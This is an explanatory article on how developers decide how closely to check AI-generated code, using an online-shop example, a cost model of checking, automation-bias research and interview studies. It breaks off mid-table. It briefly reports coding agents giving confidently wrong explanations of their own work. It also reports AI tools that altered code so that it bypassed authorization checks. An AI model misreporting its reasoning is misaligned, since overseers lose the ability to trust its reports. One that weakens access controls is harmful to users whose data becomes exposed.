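# Accepting AI-generated code in throwaway and high-stakes changes: what gets checked and what goes wrong

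## What counts as a throwaway change, and what does accepting AI code involve?

AI coding tools use large language models to write code, either by continuing what a developer is typing or by answering a request in ordinary language. Many developers say they read the output carefully when it handles money or customer records, but only glance at it when it is a prototype or a script they will run once. Whether that is sensible depends partly on what happens to the code between when a tool proposes it and when someone relies on it.

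A developer at an online shop might make both kinds of change in one day. In the morning, a colleague in marketing asks how many customers ordered twice in October. The developer asks an AI tool for a script to count them from a file of orders, runs the forty lines it produces, sees a believable number, emails the number and forgets the script. In the afternoon, the developer asks the same tool for a function that refunds customers whose orders arrive damaged. The function is also about forty lines long, but this time the developer reads them all, checks what happens when a customer presses the refund button twice, finds that the shop would pay twice, and fixes the fault before going any further.

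Each block of code is an AI suggestion, which can be anything from a few words completed in the editor to a whole set of edits. The developer accepted both. Accepting a suggestion means keeping it, whether or not anyone has read it. The person who accepts the code counts as its author, even though a machine wrote it. The difference was in the author's check, which is the reading and testing the author does before submitting the code.

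A change is a set of edits that a developer submits together to a codebase, the shared files from which a team builds its software. The refund function is a high-stakes change because its failure would cause serious or hard-to-reverse harm. The counting script is a throwaway change because its author expects to discard it or expects it to matter little. Prototypes and debugging aids are usually throwaway changes too. A script that never leaves a laptop isn't strictly a change, since nobody submits it, but developers treat it like a throwaway change.

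Trust and reliance also differ in this example. Trust is a belief that the tool's output is good, and reliance is acting on that output. The developer may have trusted the tool no more in the morning than in the afternoon, and relied on the script without reading it only because a wrong count would mean nothing worse than an apologetic email. Researchers often use the acceptance rate, the share of suggestions shown that developers accept, as a rough measure of trust. This developer's rate that day is 100%, which doesn't reflect the difference in how much they checked the code.

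### The path to production

Production is the live system that real users and data depend on. On a typical team, the refund function reaches production through a pull request, a proposed change on a platform such as GitHub that others can comment on before it becomes part of the codebase.

| Step | What happens | How the code can pass unread |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion | The tool proposes the refund code | Nobody has read it yet |
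| Acceptance | The developer keeps it | One keystroke or click is enough |
| Author's check | The developer reads the code, runs it and tries awkward cases | Nothing enforces this step |
| Automated tests | A server runs the project's tests on the change | The tests run code; no person reads it |
| Review | A person or tool other than the author examines the change | An AI tool may do it, a colleague may approve at a glance, or the team may not require it |
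| Merge | The change becomes part of the shared codebase | A rule can merge it as soon as the tests pass |
| Deployment | The new version goes live | A script can do this without anyone opening the code |

A change can therefore reach the codebase without a person reading any of it. The author may also check it carefully, but the project's history doesn't record that check, so a function someone studied for an hour looks the same in the codebase as one nobody opened.

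Automated tests are small programs that run a piece of the software and compare the result with an expected one. They can catch errors only in the code they run. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study by Dipongkor and colleagues of 4,882 pull requests from AI agents. Existing tests covered 61.5% of the added executable lines in Java and 27.0% in Python. Among the pull requests that changed both code and tests, the agents' tests raised coverage in only 35.9% of the Java cases and 22.5% of the Python ones. Tests may therefore pass even though most of the new code never ran. For example, the refund function that pays twice would pass all of the shop's tests unless one of them simulated pressing the button twice.

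Review is the step at which an outsider could notice a problem, but that outsider need not be human. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, an automated Claude reviewer goes through proposed changes before they merge, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. The position paper *The End of Code Review* (2026) proposes AI review as a possible mandatory gate that would pass or block a change much as a compiler does. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests had no recorded review, although a maintainer can look at a change without leaving a comment.

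The counting script went through almost none of this. The developer accepted the suggestion and ran it on one laptop, which is harmless while the script stays there. But suppose marketing wants the same count every Monday. The developer copies the script to a company server, sets it to run weekly, and later connects its output to an email that sends repeat customers a discount. Moving throwaway code into production, or into something production depends on, is called promotion. None of these steps requires anyone to go back and read the forty lines.

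### Accepting lines and accepting whole changes

How much code a developer accepts at once depends on the kind of tool. Completion tools work inside the editor. When the developer starts typing a function, the tool shows a possible continuation in grey, which the developer can accept with a keystroke. The suggestion is usually a line or a block, and it appears where the developer is already thinking about the surrounding code.

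A coding agent carries out a whole task. Milanese and colleagues describe it as a language model in a loop with access to outside tools, where the system executes the model's action, feeds the result back to the model, and repeats until the task counts as complete. If a developer asked in one sentence for refunds on damaged orders, an agent would search the shop's codebase, edit the payment code, add a column to the database, put a button on the order page, write and run some tests, fix whatever failed, and open a pull request with several hundred lines for the developer to see.

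With completions, a developer accepts or rejects a few lines at a time, and rejecting them takes one keystroke. With an agent, the developer tends to accept or reject a finished change, which contains many small decisions they never saw as separate choices, such as how to round a refund or what to do if the bank's server does not answer. To reject one of those decisions, the developer has to find it first. Some developers still read everything, but the tool no longer shows them the code a few lines at a time, so it is easy to run the result, see the button work, and accept the whole change.

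Agents also make it harder to tell the author's own check from a review. The practitioner study *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that agent-written pull requests are most often examined only by the person who invoked the agent. Whether that counts as a review depends on whether the agent is treated as the author or as a tool. Treating it as a tool is more cautious and fits the definition of the author as whoever accepts the code, but it means nobody independent has seen the change. The person who wrote the request tends to look for what they wanted, so they are likely to miss whatever the request left out.

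More than 40% of pull requests in September 2026 began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to GitHub's annual figures, reported in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026). This share is a minimum, because GitHub can count only the agents that leave traces. About 87% of the agent-drafted pull requests touched several files, compared with 79% of those with no detected agent.

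Those figures count proposals, many of which never merge. For merged code, Anthropic reports that as of May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's own codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before it launched its coding agent in February 2025. This figure counts lines merged to production that the company can attribute to Claude. Its leaders have also publicly estimated 90% or more, but that estimate includes scripts and experimental code, so part of the gap comes from counting throwaway work. Anthropic builds and sells the tool, and its share of AI-written code is probably well above that of a typical software team.

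### Four things "low-stakes" can mean

When developers call a change low-stakes they may have any of four properties in mind.

- Small size: the change touches few lines or files.
- Low priority: nobody is waiting for it, and it sits at the bottom of the list.
- Short expected life: the author plans to delete it soon.
- Little harm if wrong: a mistake would be cheap and easy to undo.

A change's size is visible as soon as the change exists, and its priority is usually written on the ticket. Its expected life is a guess. The harm it could do depends on what the code can reach and who relies on it, which may not be clear from the code. People treat these four properties as one because they often coincide, as in the morning's counting script, and because size and priority are easier to judge than harm.

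A small, temporary change can still be high-stakes. Suppose a shop has an internal page that lists customers' names and addresses, and the rule for opening it is `logged_in and is_staff`. A temporary worker can't get in because nobody has marked their account as staff yet. The ticket is low priority, and the fix only has to last until Friday. An AI tool changes the rule to `logged_in or is_staff`. The developer sees that the temporary worker can now get in, and the existing test still passes because it only checks that staff can open the page. But any customer who logs in can now see every customer's name and address.

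Faults like the one in this invented example do occur. *Vibe Coding*, by the newsletter writer addyo, relays an engineer's account of AI tools that added sensitive parts to a web application with no login requirement and altered existing parts so that they bypassed authorization checks. This single account doesn't show how often such faults occur. Anthropic describes a small cause with large effects in its own systems, where a single obscure debugging flag was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs after a routine upgrade.

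A short life is just as poor a guide to how much harm a change can do. A script that removes duplicate customers from the live database may run for ten seconds and then be discarded, but the deletions remain, and if it identified duplicates wrongly, the shop has lost real accounts. A prototype sales dashboard may run to 3,000 lines and still do no harm if it only shows invented data to three colleagues. Urgent work can be harmless too. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) had an AI build a custom Mac application for a conference talk the night before he gave it, but a bug would probably have meant only an awkward half hour.

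A change can therefore be both throwaway and high-stakes, like the ten-second deletion script, because "throwaway" describes what the author expects of the code and "high-stakes" describes what happens if the code fails.

### Vibe coding

"Vibe coding", the best-known name for accepting code unread, comes from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla. Sarkar and Drosos (2025), in *Vibe coding*, date his post on X to 2 February 2025. In the full text, which Willison (2025) reproduces, Karpathy describes a kind of coding in which the programmer can "forget that the code even exists". He talks to the tool, always presses "Accept All", and no longer reads the diffs, which show the lines a change adds and removes. He pastes error messages back in without comment, and if a bug persists, he works around it or asks for random changes until it goes away. The code grows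 past what he can readily understand. He limits his approval, calling the method "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects".

In the terms above, Karpathy accepts the code without reading it during the author's check, as a deliberate policy. He still does some testing, by running the program and watching what it does. Review and deployment do not come up, because a weekend project normally has neither.

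The term "vibe coding" spread much faster than the limit Karpathy had put on it. According to *Good Vibrations?* (Pimenova, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2025), a Reddit forum for vibe coding opened six days after his post and had about 156,000 members by September 2025, while the term still had no agreed definition. Sarkar and Drosos counted as vibe coding whatever programmers called by that name. They analysed five videos of such sessions, more than eight hours in all, found through searches in March and April 2025. The programmers scanned the generated code quickly, tested the application and sometimes edited by hand, so they were not vibe coding as Karpathy had described it. Karpathy often wasn't either, since he remarked that March, in a comment Willison preserved, that in practice he rarely went "full out" and more often still looked at the code.

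By 2026 many people were using "vibe coding" for any work in which an agent writes all the code. Martin Fowler (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, objects that programmers who review the agent's code and care about its structure have not forgotten that it exists. He calls their work agentic programming and reserves "vibe coding" for building software by prompting, without looking at any of the code. The narrower sense is more useful because it tells readers that the developer did not read the code, whereas in the wider sense the developer may have read all, some or none of it.

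Fowler also draws the boundary differently from Karpathy, whose remark is about how long the software will last. Fowler agrees that it should be disposable, but adds conditions that concern harm. He says only its author, or a close group who understand and accept the risks, should use it, and he warns about software with access to sensitive information. A weekend project that stores the passwords of forty friends would therefore fail Fowler's test, even though it would pass Karpathy's.

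## When does it make sense to skip checking AI code?

Karpathy's condition for leaving code unread and Fowler's both fit into one piece of arithmetic, which compares the cost of a check with the loss the check is likely to prevent. It needs four numbers:

- p is the chance that the code contains a consequential defect, one that would cause a real loss in use.
- d is the chance that checking finds the defect, if there is one.
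- L is the loss if the defect goes live.
- c is the cost of checking, mostly the developer's time.

Suppose a change has a defect with probability p, and a defect that gets through causes a loss of L. A developer who doesn't check has an expected loss of p × L, averaged over many similar changes. A developer who checks spends c every time and catches a defect with probability d, so the expected loss is c + p × (1 − d) × L. Checking therefore reduces the expected loss by p × d × L − c, and is worthwhile when p × d × L exceeds c.

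In this example with invented numbers, the online shop's counting script and refund function each have a 5% chance of containing a defect (p). A check has a 60% chance of catching the defect (d) and costs $50 (c). A defect costs $100 in the script and $50,000 in the refund function. Checking the script therefore saves 0.05 × 0.6 × $100 = $3 on average, while checking the refund function saves $1,500. The script's check costs more than it saves, so the developer was right to email the marketing figure without reading the forty lines, even though the script was as likely to be wrong as the refund function. With these values of p, d and c, a check is worth its cost when a defect would cost more than about $1,667.

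The $3 figure is for a $50 check, and a cheaper check may still be worth doing. On the same script, a one-minute glance that costs $1 and finds 30% of defects saves $1.50.

The refund function deserves more than one check. If each further $50 of checking finds 60% of the remaining defects, successive checks are worth $1,500, $600, $240, $96 and $38.40, so the developer should stop after the fourth. On these numbers, under-checking important code is the more expensive mistake, because stopping after the first check gives up a net $786, while reading the counting script needlessly wastes only $47.

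### When throwaway code might reach production

The $100 loss assumes that the script stays on the laptop. Let q be the chance that someone promotes it, and suppose that a defect in promoted code costs the full $50,000. The average loss from a defect is then 50,000q + 100(1 − q) dollars, and checking now pays when

0.03 × (100 + 49,900q) > 50

where 0.03 is p × d. Dividing by 0.03 gives 100 + 49,900q > 1,667, so q must be above about 3.1%, or roughly one script in 32. Above that rate, checking every throwaway change beats never checking any. If a defect in production would cost $500,000, the threshold falls to about 0.3%.

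A team that doesn't track what happens to its scripts can't know whether q is above or below the threshold. To be 95% confident that q is below 3.1%, it would have to track 94 throwaway changes until they were no longer used and find that none had been promoted.

### Checking at promotion instead

Instead of checking every script now, a team can check the few that matter when it promotes them, as long as people notice the promotion. A later check costs more, since the author has forgotten the code or someone else has to learn it. Suppose it costs $100 and still finds 60% of defects, and q is 5%.

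| Policy | Checking cost per change | Expected loss left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | $0 | $129.75 | $129.75 |
| Check everything now | $50.00 | $51.90 | $101.90 |
| Check at promotion, 20% noticed | $1.00 | $114.75 | $115.75 |
| Check at promotion, 50% noticed | $2.50 | $92.25 | $94.75 |
| Check at promotion, all noticed | $5.00 | $54.75 | $59.75 |

Waiting to check code until someone promotes it is better than checking everything now if the team notices more than about 40% of promotions, a break-even point between the 20% and 50% rows. Compared with never checking, checking everything now saves 0.03 × $2,595, or $77.85, and costs $50, a gain of $27.85 per change. A check at promotion saves $1,500 and costs $100, a gain of $1,400, but only 5% of changes are promoted, and the team checks only the promotions it notices. If n is the share noticed, the gain per change is 0.05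 × n × $1,400, or $70n, which is more than $27.85 when n is above 39.8%.

The higher q is, the larger the share of promotions the team has to notice for skipping the check to make sense. That share is about 73% when q is 10%. Once q passes about 48%, checking now is better even if the team notices every promotion.

Whether 40% is easy or hard to reach depends on what a promotion looks like. None of the steps that took the counting script from a laptop to the shop's customers looks much like a release, and the person who added the email might not have known that nobody had read the script.

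### What the thresholds assume

Both thresholds depend on assumptions that can fail, and most of the failures have a predictable effect.

- The chance of a defect is the same for throwaway and production code. If developers write vaguer requests for prototypes, p is higher there and checking pays sooner.
- The average loss is all that matters. A $50,000 average may consist of many harmless defects and one ruinous one, and a small company that couldn't survive the ruinous one should check more than the formula advises.
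- Fixing a defect costs nothing. If a repair costs R, the saving from a check is p × d × (L − R), which leaves even less reason to check code with a $100 loss.
- A late check works as well as an early one. If it finds only 40% of defects, the team has to notice about 62% of promotions.
- A defect does no harm between promotion and the late check. A script that deletes customer records could do all its damage on the first run.
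- Promotion has nothing to do with whether the code is faulty. In practice people are more likely to promote a script that seems to work, so promoted code probably has fewer defects, and the ones it has are harder to spot.
- Repeated checks find different defects. A person who misread the code once may well misread it again, and the third and fourth checks of the refund function would then be worth less than $240 and $96.

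### Many small risks

Suppose a team accepts 1,000 throwaway changes without checking them and later promotes 3% to production. At a 5% defect rate, those 30 changes carry 1.5 consequential defects. The same team makes 100 high-stakes changes and checks each one once. Five have defects, the checks find three, and two go live. The unchecked throwaway changes therefore contribute nearly as many live defects as the high-stakes ones. If the team instead gives each high-stakes change the four checks justified by the arithmetic, only about 0.13 of those defects go live, and most live defects come from the throwaway changes.

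Yet each decision to skip was correct by the rule, since 3% is just below the threshold. Checking all 1,000 changes would cost $50,000 and save about $47,900. That comparison is the same at higher volume, but more defects go live, with 7.5 a year at 5,000 throwaway changes. Catching promotions is much cheaper. If the team notices half of the thirty and checks those, it spends $1,500 and saves $22,500.

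### What a check costs when a machine does it

The $50 price is for a person to read the code, and an AI review can cost much less. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches that coding agents had written for Django, a widely used Python web framework. All the patches had passed a benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort cost about 9 cents a review in model fees. It rejected 29 of the 55 wrong patches and 2 of the 35 correct ones, so d was about 53%. No combination of model and effort caught more than 55% of the wrong patches.

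With c at 9 cents, checking even the counting script seems to pay, because it saves about $2.64. But somebody has to look into each flag, and among 1,000 scripts with a 5% defect rate, the reviewer would flag about 26 faulty ones and 54 sound ones. For scripts that nobody promotes, the check pays only if handling a flag costs less than about $31. Even if each flag takes $50 of a developer's time, the promotion threshold is only about 0.1%, compared with 3.1% for a human check. A team that can run such a reviewer automatically has little reason to leave throwaway code unchecked.

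That result depends on a value of d measured on one project. Shen and colleagues' patches were hard cases by design, and for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original request may not have required the behaviour the patch got wrong, so 53% may be too low for ordinary mistakes. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 open-source changes, each containing a bug that people later found and fixed. The best reviewer named the bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time, up from 47.7% for the best model about five months earlier. For bugs people found only after the merge, the figure was 64.2%. Performance dropped by as much as 25.5% on 800 further changes from one company's private code, where finding more of the bugs required knowledge of the surrounding project.

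The weakness with surrounding context matters when someone moves a throwaway script into production. The counting script may be correct for one clean file and wrong for the live order system, and a reviewer that sees only the script can't detect the problem.

Running the same machine check several times may not help much. When Shen and colleagues repeated 20 Opus reviews, none of the verdicts changed. Two wrong patches also got past all three models at all three effort settings, 18 reviews in total. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) warn more generally in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that using AI to verify AI can create false confidence, because the systems share blind spots.

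It is better to ask an AI reviewer only for the probability that code is correct, and to decide separately how bad a mistake would be and how strict to be. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) had four AI reviewers estimate this probability under two prompts, one treating both kinds of error as equally bad and the other treating one kind as ten times as harmful. Under the second prompt, all four did worse than a policy of rejecting everything. Applying the strict threshold outside the model, to each reviewer's estimate from the first prompt, reduced losses for all four, although hardly any code then passed.

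### Models that let the amount of checking vary

The formula treats checking as a yes-or-no choice. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) instead models a worker who chooses how long to look, with each extra minute less likely than the last to turn up a defect. In its example, a defect takes five minutes on average to find, ten minutes to repair, and 600 minutes to deal with if it escapes. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than about 0.85% of drafts are defective. Above that rate, a worker who knows the true error rate should check until the remaining chance of a defect falls to about 0.85%, which takes longer when the tool is worse.

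A better tool therefore shortens the checking but doesn't reduce the number of defects that get through, until the tool is good enough for checking to stop altogether. Teams that expect fewer defects with each new model may only get their work done faster.

In the model, a worker who believes the tool errs ten times less often than it does saves about 12 minutes of visible time per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall, once someone has dealt with the extra defects. A worker who believes it errs ten times more often than it does loses only about 7 minutes. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer that checked AI-drafted briefs against company filings. When he gave the reviewer an error rate ten times too low, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures than it did with the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none. The test used one AI model following explicit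 costs, so it demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't show that developers behave the same way.

A developer needs 352 consecutive clean audits of the same kind of task to be 95% confident that a tool meets Lijo's threshold for skipping checks, so a few good weeks are not enough evidence to stop checking.

A single clean check is also weaker evidence than it may feel. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) studies how far a partial check should raise confidence in everything an AI has produced. With the invented numbers above, Bayes' rule shows that a clean check lowers the chance of a defect from 5% to about 2.1%, so about one in 48 changes that pass would still be faulty.

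So far, the person deciding whether to check has also been the one who bears the loss. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) instead models a worker whose loss from failure differs from the employer's. The worker chooses whether to hand a task to AI and how hard to verify the result, weighing their own effort against their own loss. They can therefore check less than the employer needs without being careless or mistaken. A small difference in how well workers detect errors can move them from careful verification to none.

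In the shop, suppose the developer would personally bear $1,000 of a $50,000 failure, in lost weekends and embarrassment. A check worth $1,500 to the shop is then worth only $30 to the developer, less than it costs. Promotion widens the gap, because the person who wrote the script may have moved to another team by the time it fails. Catalini and colleagues make a similar argument about whole economies, that when AI output is cheap to produce and expensive to verify, it becomes rational for each firm to release it unverified while others carry the risk. Their model is theoretical and assumes that scarce human time will keep limiting verification, an assumption that 9-cent reviews partly undercut.

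*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) proposes a "Verification Tax", the cost of testing, reviewing and reworking AI changes divided by the cost of generating them. A team could lower this ratio by approving everything, so it doesn't settle how much checking is right. The paper therefore advises cutting verification costs only while holding reliability fixed.

### Why developers misjudge p

The arithmetic helps only if a developer's guesses are roughly right. A developer about to accept a script goes by a feeling about the tool rather than an explicit estimate such as p = 5%, and research on older kinds of automation describes how such feelings go wrong.

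Lee and See reviewed research on autopilots, factory controllers and similar systems in *Trust in automation* (2004). They call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust leads people to rely on the system when they shouldn't, and distrust leads them to reject useful help. In the formula, overtrust means estimating p too low.

Two further properties of trust, resolution and specificity, explain why a developer can have a reasonable general opinion of a tool and still be wrong about a particular change. Resolution is how much a developer's trust changes with a tool's ability. A developer with poor resolution trusts a tool that fails once in 20 tasks about as much as one that fails once in 200. Specificity is whether that trust is tied to particular functions and moments. A tool may be excellent at parsing files and poor at handling time zones, and a developer who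 trusts the tool as a whole will use the same p for both.

Trust also reinforces itself. Lee and See describe a loop in which people monitor a trusted system less, miss its occasional faults, and so trust it more. Throwaway code is prone to this loop. If nobody checks the counting script, a wrong total looks the same as a right one, and the developer counts it as another success. Developers may discover such errors much later. In the survey reported in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), 99.1% of respondents had at least once accepted AI code that later revealed a subtle bug.

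Developers can also check too much. Lee and See report that a system's worst behaviour tends to affect people's trust the most, so one memorable failure can make a developer check far more than necessary. They also note that people who rarely look at reliable automation may be balancing the effort of looking against the chance of failure, as the expected-loss rule recommends. Light checking of throwaway code therefore shows overtrust only if it stays light when the chance of failure (p) or the resulting loss (L) rises.

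The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias, a more specific failure, as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. This bias leads people to act on wrong advice and overlook problems that the system didn't flag. A review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found it in both experts and novices and concluded that training and instructions can't prevent it.

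The strongest illustration comes from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

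If developers react similarly, a run of good suggestions will lower their estimate of p just before a bad one arrives, and seeing the tool's answer first will lower d by making them worse at finding its faults. The 60% in the worked example would then be too high for a tired developer reading plausible code. The radiology figures can't be applied directly to developers, because the AI was simulated and nearly a third of its later suggestions were wrong.

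### Why developers misjudge L

Trust in the tool is a belief about p, the chance that the code is wrong, and Lee and See treat perceived risk as a separate influence on whether people rely on automation. But trust can still distort the estimate of L, the loss if the code is wrong, particularly when circumstances change. Lee and See call for trust that adjusts when a new situation alters what the automation can do. Promoting a script to a higher-stakes use is such a change. After ten uneventful Mondays the weekly script feels safe, and it still feels safe to the developer who connects it to the discount email, although a wrong count now gives away money. The ten good weeks are some evidence about p, but they don't show how much a wrong count could lose.

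Fixed labels also fail to account for changes in the stakes. *PA-User* (2026), a simulation of how people handle AI-generated content, gives each subject a constant level of stakes, such as 0.95 for medicine and 0.20 for simple explanations. Its simulated user accepts everything when the stakes are zero. A developer who labels a script "throwaway" and never revisits the label is following much the same rule.

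Automation bias can also lead people to miss errors when a tool doesn't warn them. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes an experiment with software that warns prescribers about dangerous medication orders. When the warnings were correct, prescribing errors fell by 58.8%. When the software failed to warn, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people working with no warnings at all, and most of the missed errors were serious. The participants seem to have assumed that no warning meant no problem.

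When an AI tool writes a clean-up script for the live customer database without mentioning the danger, the developer may take the lack of a warning as a sign that a mistake would do little damage. But the tool may have had no information about which database the script would touch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants in which people corrected wrong AI suggestions less often when correcting them took extra effort. Finding out what a script can reach usually takes more effort than reading it.

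## What do developers say they check?

Developers mostly report following something close to the expected-loss rule, relaxing when a mistake would do little harm and taking care when it would do a lot. A developer working on payments may take care by trusting the tool less, refusing to use it there, or using it and reading the result closely. Only close reading is an author's check, and few researchers have asked directly how it varies with the stakes.

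### Trust and caution

The earliest interviews date from when AI tools mostly completed code in the editor. For *Investigating and Designing for Trust in AI-powered Code Generation Tools* (2024), Wang, Cheng and colleagues interviewed 17 software engineers in July and August 2022. All worked at one large technology company and had used GitHub Copilot, nine of them daily. For a week beforehand, the engineers collected moments when the tool had pleased, disappointed or surprised them, so the interviews dealt with real incidents.

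The engineers' trust varied with the stakes. One was wary of using AI on code where a fault could affect millions of customers. Another would trust Copilot for a proof of concept but not in production. A third would let it make suggestions for high-stakes work but not write the code that went live. Because these engineers avoided using the tool's code when the stakes were high, their answers don't show how closely they would have read it.

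Trust also varied with task difficulty. One engineer relied on Copilot for small, standard jobs and expected little from it on open-ended ones. Small jobs are often unimportant too, so it is hard to tell from an interview whether engineers relax because a task is easy or because little is at stake. Most of the engineers judged the tool by their own experience. One said that it took three good suggestions to build trust and one bad one to lose it, which fits Lee and See's observation that a system's worst behaviour has the most influence on trust.

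Kudriavtseva, Hotak and Gadyatskaya (2025) surveyed 105 people between May and July 2024 for *My Code Is Less Secure with Gen AI*. They recruited through their own networks, LinkedIn, and software engineering and security conferences, and about half of the respondents were not professional developers. In the survey, 61% said they were more cautious about deploying AI code to production than about deploying their own, but only 44% said they spent more time reviewing its security. At least 17% therefore reported being more cautious without spending more time on security review. Some of them may test more or deploy less AI code.

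### Which work developers hand to an agent

By 2025, tools could carry out whole tasks, and researchers began asking what developers were willing to delegate. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, observed 13 experienced developers and surveyed others between August and October 2025. They emailed the survey to 4,141 GitHub users who had been active on AI-related projects, received 249 responses and analysed 99. Those 99 respondents had at least three years' professional experience, and 12.8 years on average.

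The researchers counted how many respondents mentioned each kind of work as suitable or unsuitable for agents.

| Kind of work | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Small or simple tasks | 33 | 1 |
| Prototypes or small projects | 12 | 0 |
| Experiments and exploring alternatives | 7 | 0 |
| Security-critical code | 2 | 5 |
| High-stakes or privacy-sensitive work | 0 | 8 |
| Business logic or work needing domain knowledge | 2 | 15 |
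| Complex tasks | 3 | 16 |
| Generating code that needs no changes or checking | 5 | 23 |

None of the 99 respondents recommended agents for high-stakes or privacy-sensitive work or objected to them for prototypes. Only eight said agents were unsuitable for high-stakes work. The counts are small because respondents chose which tasks to write about and answered in their own words, so the other 91 may have agreed, disagreed or not thought of it.

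Respondents objected more often to delegating complex tasks and business logic than to delegating high-stakes work. Complexity and missing knowledge raise p, the chance of a defect, while high stakes raise L, the loss if a defect goes live. Based on these counts, developers seem to decide what to delegate more by how well they expect the agent to do than by how much harm a failure would cause.

The same mixture appears in Anthropic (2025), which surveyed 132 of the company's engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. One engineer said that throwaway debugging or research code goes "straight to Claude", while they did conceptually difficult work and design problems themselves. This contrasts disposable code with difficult code, and many difficult problems are harmless. But more than half of the staff said they could fully delegate at most 20% of their work, and in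 explaining why, they described checking Claude's output, particularly for complex or high-stakes tasks.

Staff also estimated that they would never have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without the tool. Their examples included interactive dashboards, small tools that speed up other tasks, and experiments that would not have been worth doing by hand. Almost by definition, this work is low priority, since nobody had thought it worth the time before. It adds to the throwaway changes that someone might later promote. Some of it may also matter more than its priority suggests, for example if a manager makes decisions from a dashboard that an engineer built only because it had become easy to build.

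Anthropic acknowledges that its staff are unusual respondents, that their answers to their employer were not anonymous, and that people with strong views about Claude were probably more likely to reply.

*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* found a similar boundary among 14 developers in Bangladesh, who were observed building a small application and then interviewed. Several kept authentication and database design for themselves, and one said he worked alone on critical tasks. But the task they most often kept was project setup, because agents chose outdated packages or versions that didn't exist. A bad package may cause trouble only much later, and choosing packages by hand takes little time.

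If careful developers write login and payment code themselves, the developers who accept AI code for it may be less careful. Interviews with the careful ones would then overstate how closely developers read high-stakes AI code.

### Reading every line or letting the agent run

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about checking agents' work. All 17 used agents in their professional work. The researchers worked at Microsoft, and so did 12 of the developers, partly because developers elsewhere hesitated to discuss confidential projects.

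One participant said they read and approved "every single line" in serious work on a larger system. Another, who built many prototypes, was content to let the agent "run wild" for demonstrations where the design didn't matter.

The researchers attribute the difference to the kind of project. An existing system contains old code and connected parts, while a new prototype depends on little else. An agent is more likely to make a mistake in an existing system, and the mistake can do more damage, so developers could be reading closely there for either reason. The developer who read every line gave another reason, which was that colleagues would rely on the developer's exact knowledge of how the code worked when making decisions in meetings.

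Even developers who valued review took shortcuts, which the researchers group into four.

Some developers read the agent's plan and assume that the code follows it. The plan is in ordinary language and is much easier to read than the code. For the shop's refund function, the plan might specify one refund for each damaged order while the code still pays twice when a customer presses the button twice. An agent's explanation of its own work can also be wrong. One participant estimated that 10% of the time, agents were wrong about why they had done something, and said the agents sounded confident anyway.

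Others treat passing tests as proof that the code is correct. One participant found test results much quicker to review than code. Another thought nobody would need to open the source code if people took full responsibility for the tests and the tests captured everything the product was supposed to do. The coverage figures from Milanese and colleagues suggest that few projects have tests that complete.

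Many developers skim the summary of changes, the list of files, or the name and inputs of each function, and ask the agent about anything odd. This can reveal a missing file or an unnecessary function, but it would probably not reveal the fault in the shop's staff page, where a single `and` became `or` and every function kept its name.

Developers also trust the agent when they don't know the area. One participant, working with an unfamiliar library, said they usually had to trust the model. Another released a feature in Go, a language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the code "looked legit". A third gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when the answers matched. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because different models can make the same mistakes.

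One researcher first saw these habits as risky shortcuts, and another saw them as a way of coping. The researchers settled on calling the habits imperfect but necessary, because reading everything an agent produces doesn't scale. The arithmetic of checking supports that judgment for the counting script but not for the refund function. The interviews don't show whether developers give up the shortcuts when the code matters.

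### Stakes or familiarity?

The Go feature suggests an alternative to the stakes explanation. Developers may read code closely when they know an area well enough to judge it, and rely on the tool when they don't. The two explanations often predict the same behaviour, because professionals do most of their important work in areas they know. But when important code is unfamiliar, a developer guided by stakes would check more than one guided by familiarity. Only the developer guided by familiarity would read trivial code in an area they know.

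Huang and colleagues observed 13 developers, who each spent 45 minutes using agents on a task of their own choosing. The researchers recorded whether the task fell within the developer's expertise, how the developer verified the result, and whether the developer reviewed the diffs.

One participant with five years' professional experience was building a login system for a data-labelling platform. The project was unpaid open-source work outside their expertise. They worked from a 70-step plan that they reviewed themselves, ran at most six steps at a time and refused some of the packages the agent proposed. But they checked the result through the interface and did not review the diffs.

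Trying out a login page can show that the right password works and a wrong one doesn't, but it usually can't show how the system stores passwords or whether someone can bypass the login. The case is therefore evidence against the idea that developers read the code whenever the stakes are high, though it isn't decisive because the participant may have seen an unpaid project as low-stakes.

The table leaves out one of the 13 participants, who wrote his own code and used the agent for explanations.

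| Kind of project | Within expertise: reviewed the diffs | Outside expertise: reviewed the diffs |
|---|---|---|
| Production work | 5 of 5 | No participants |
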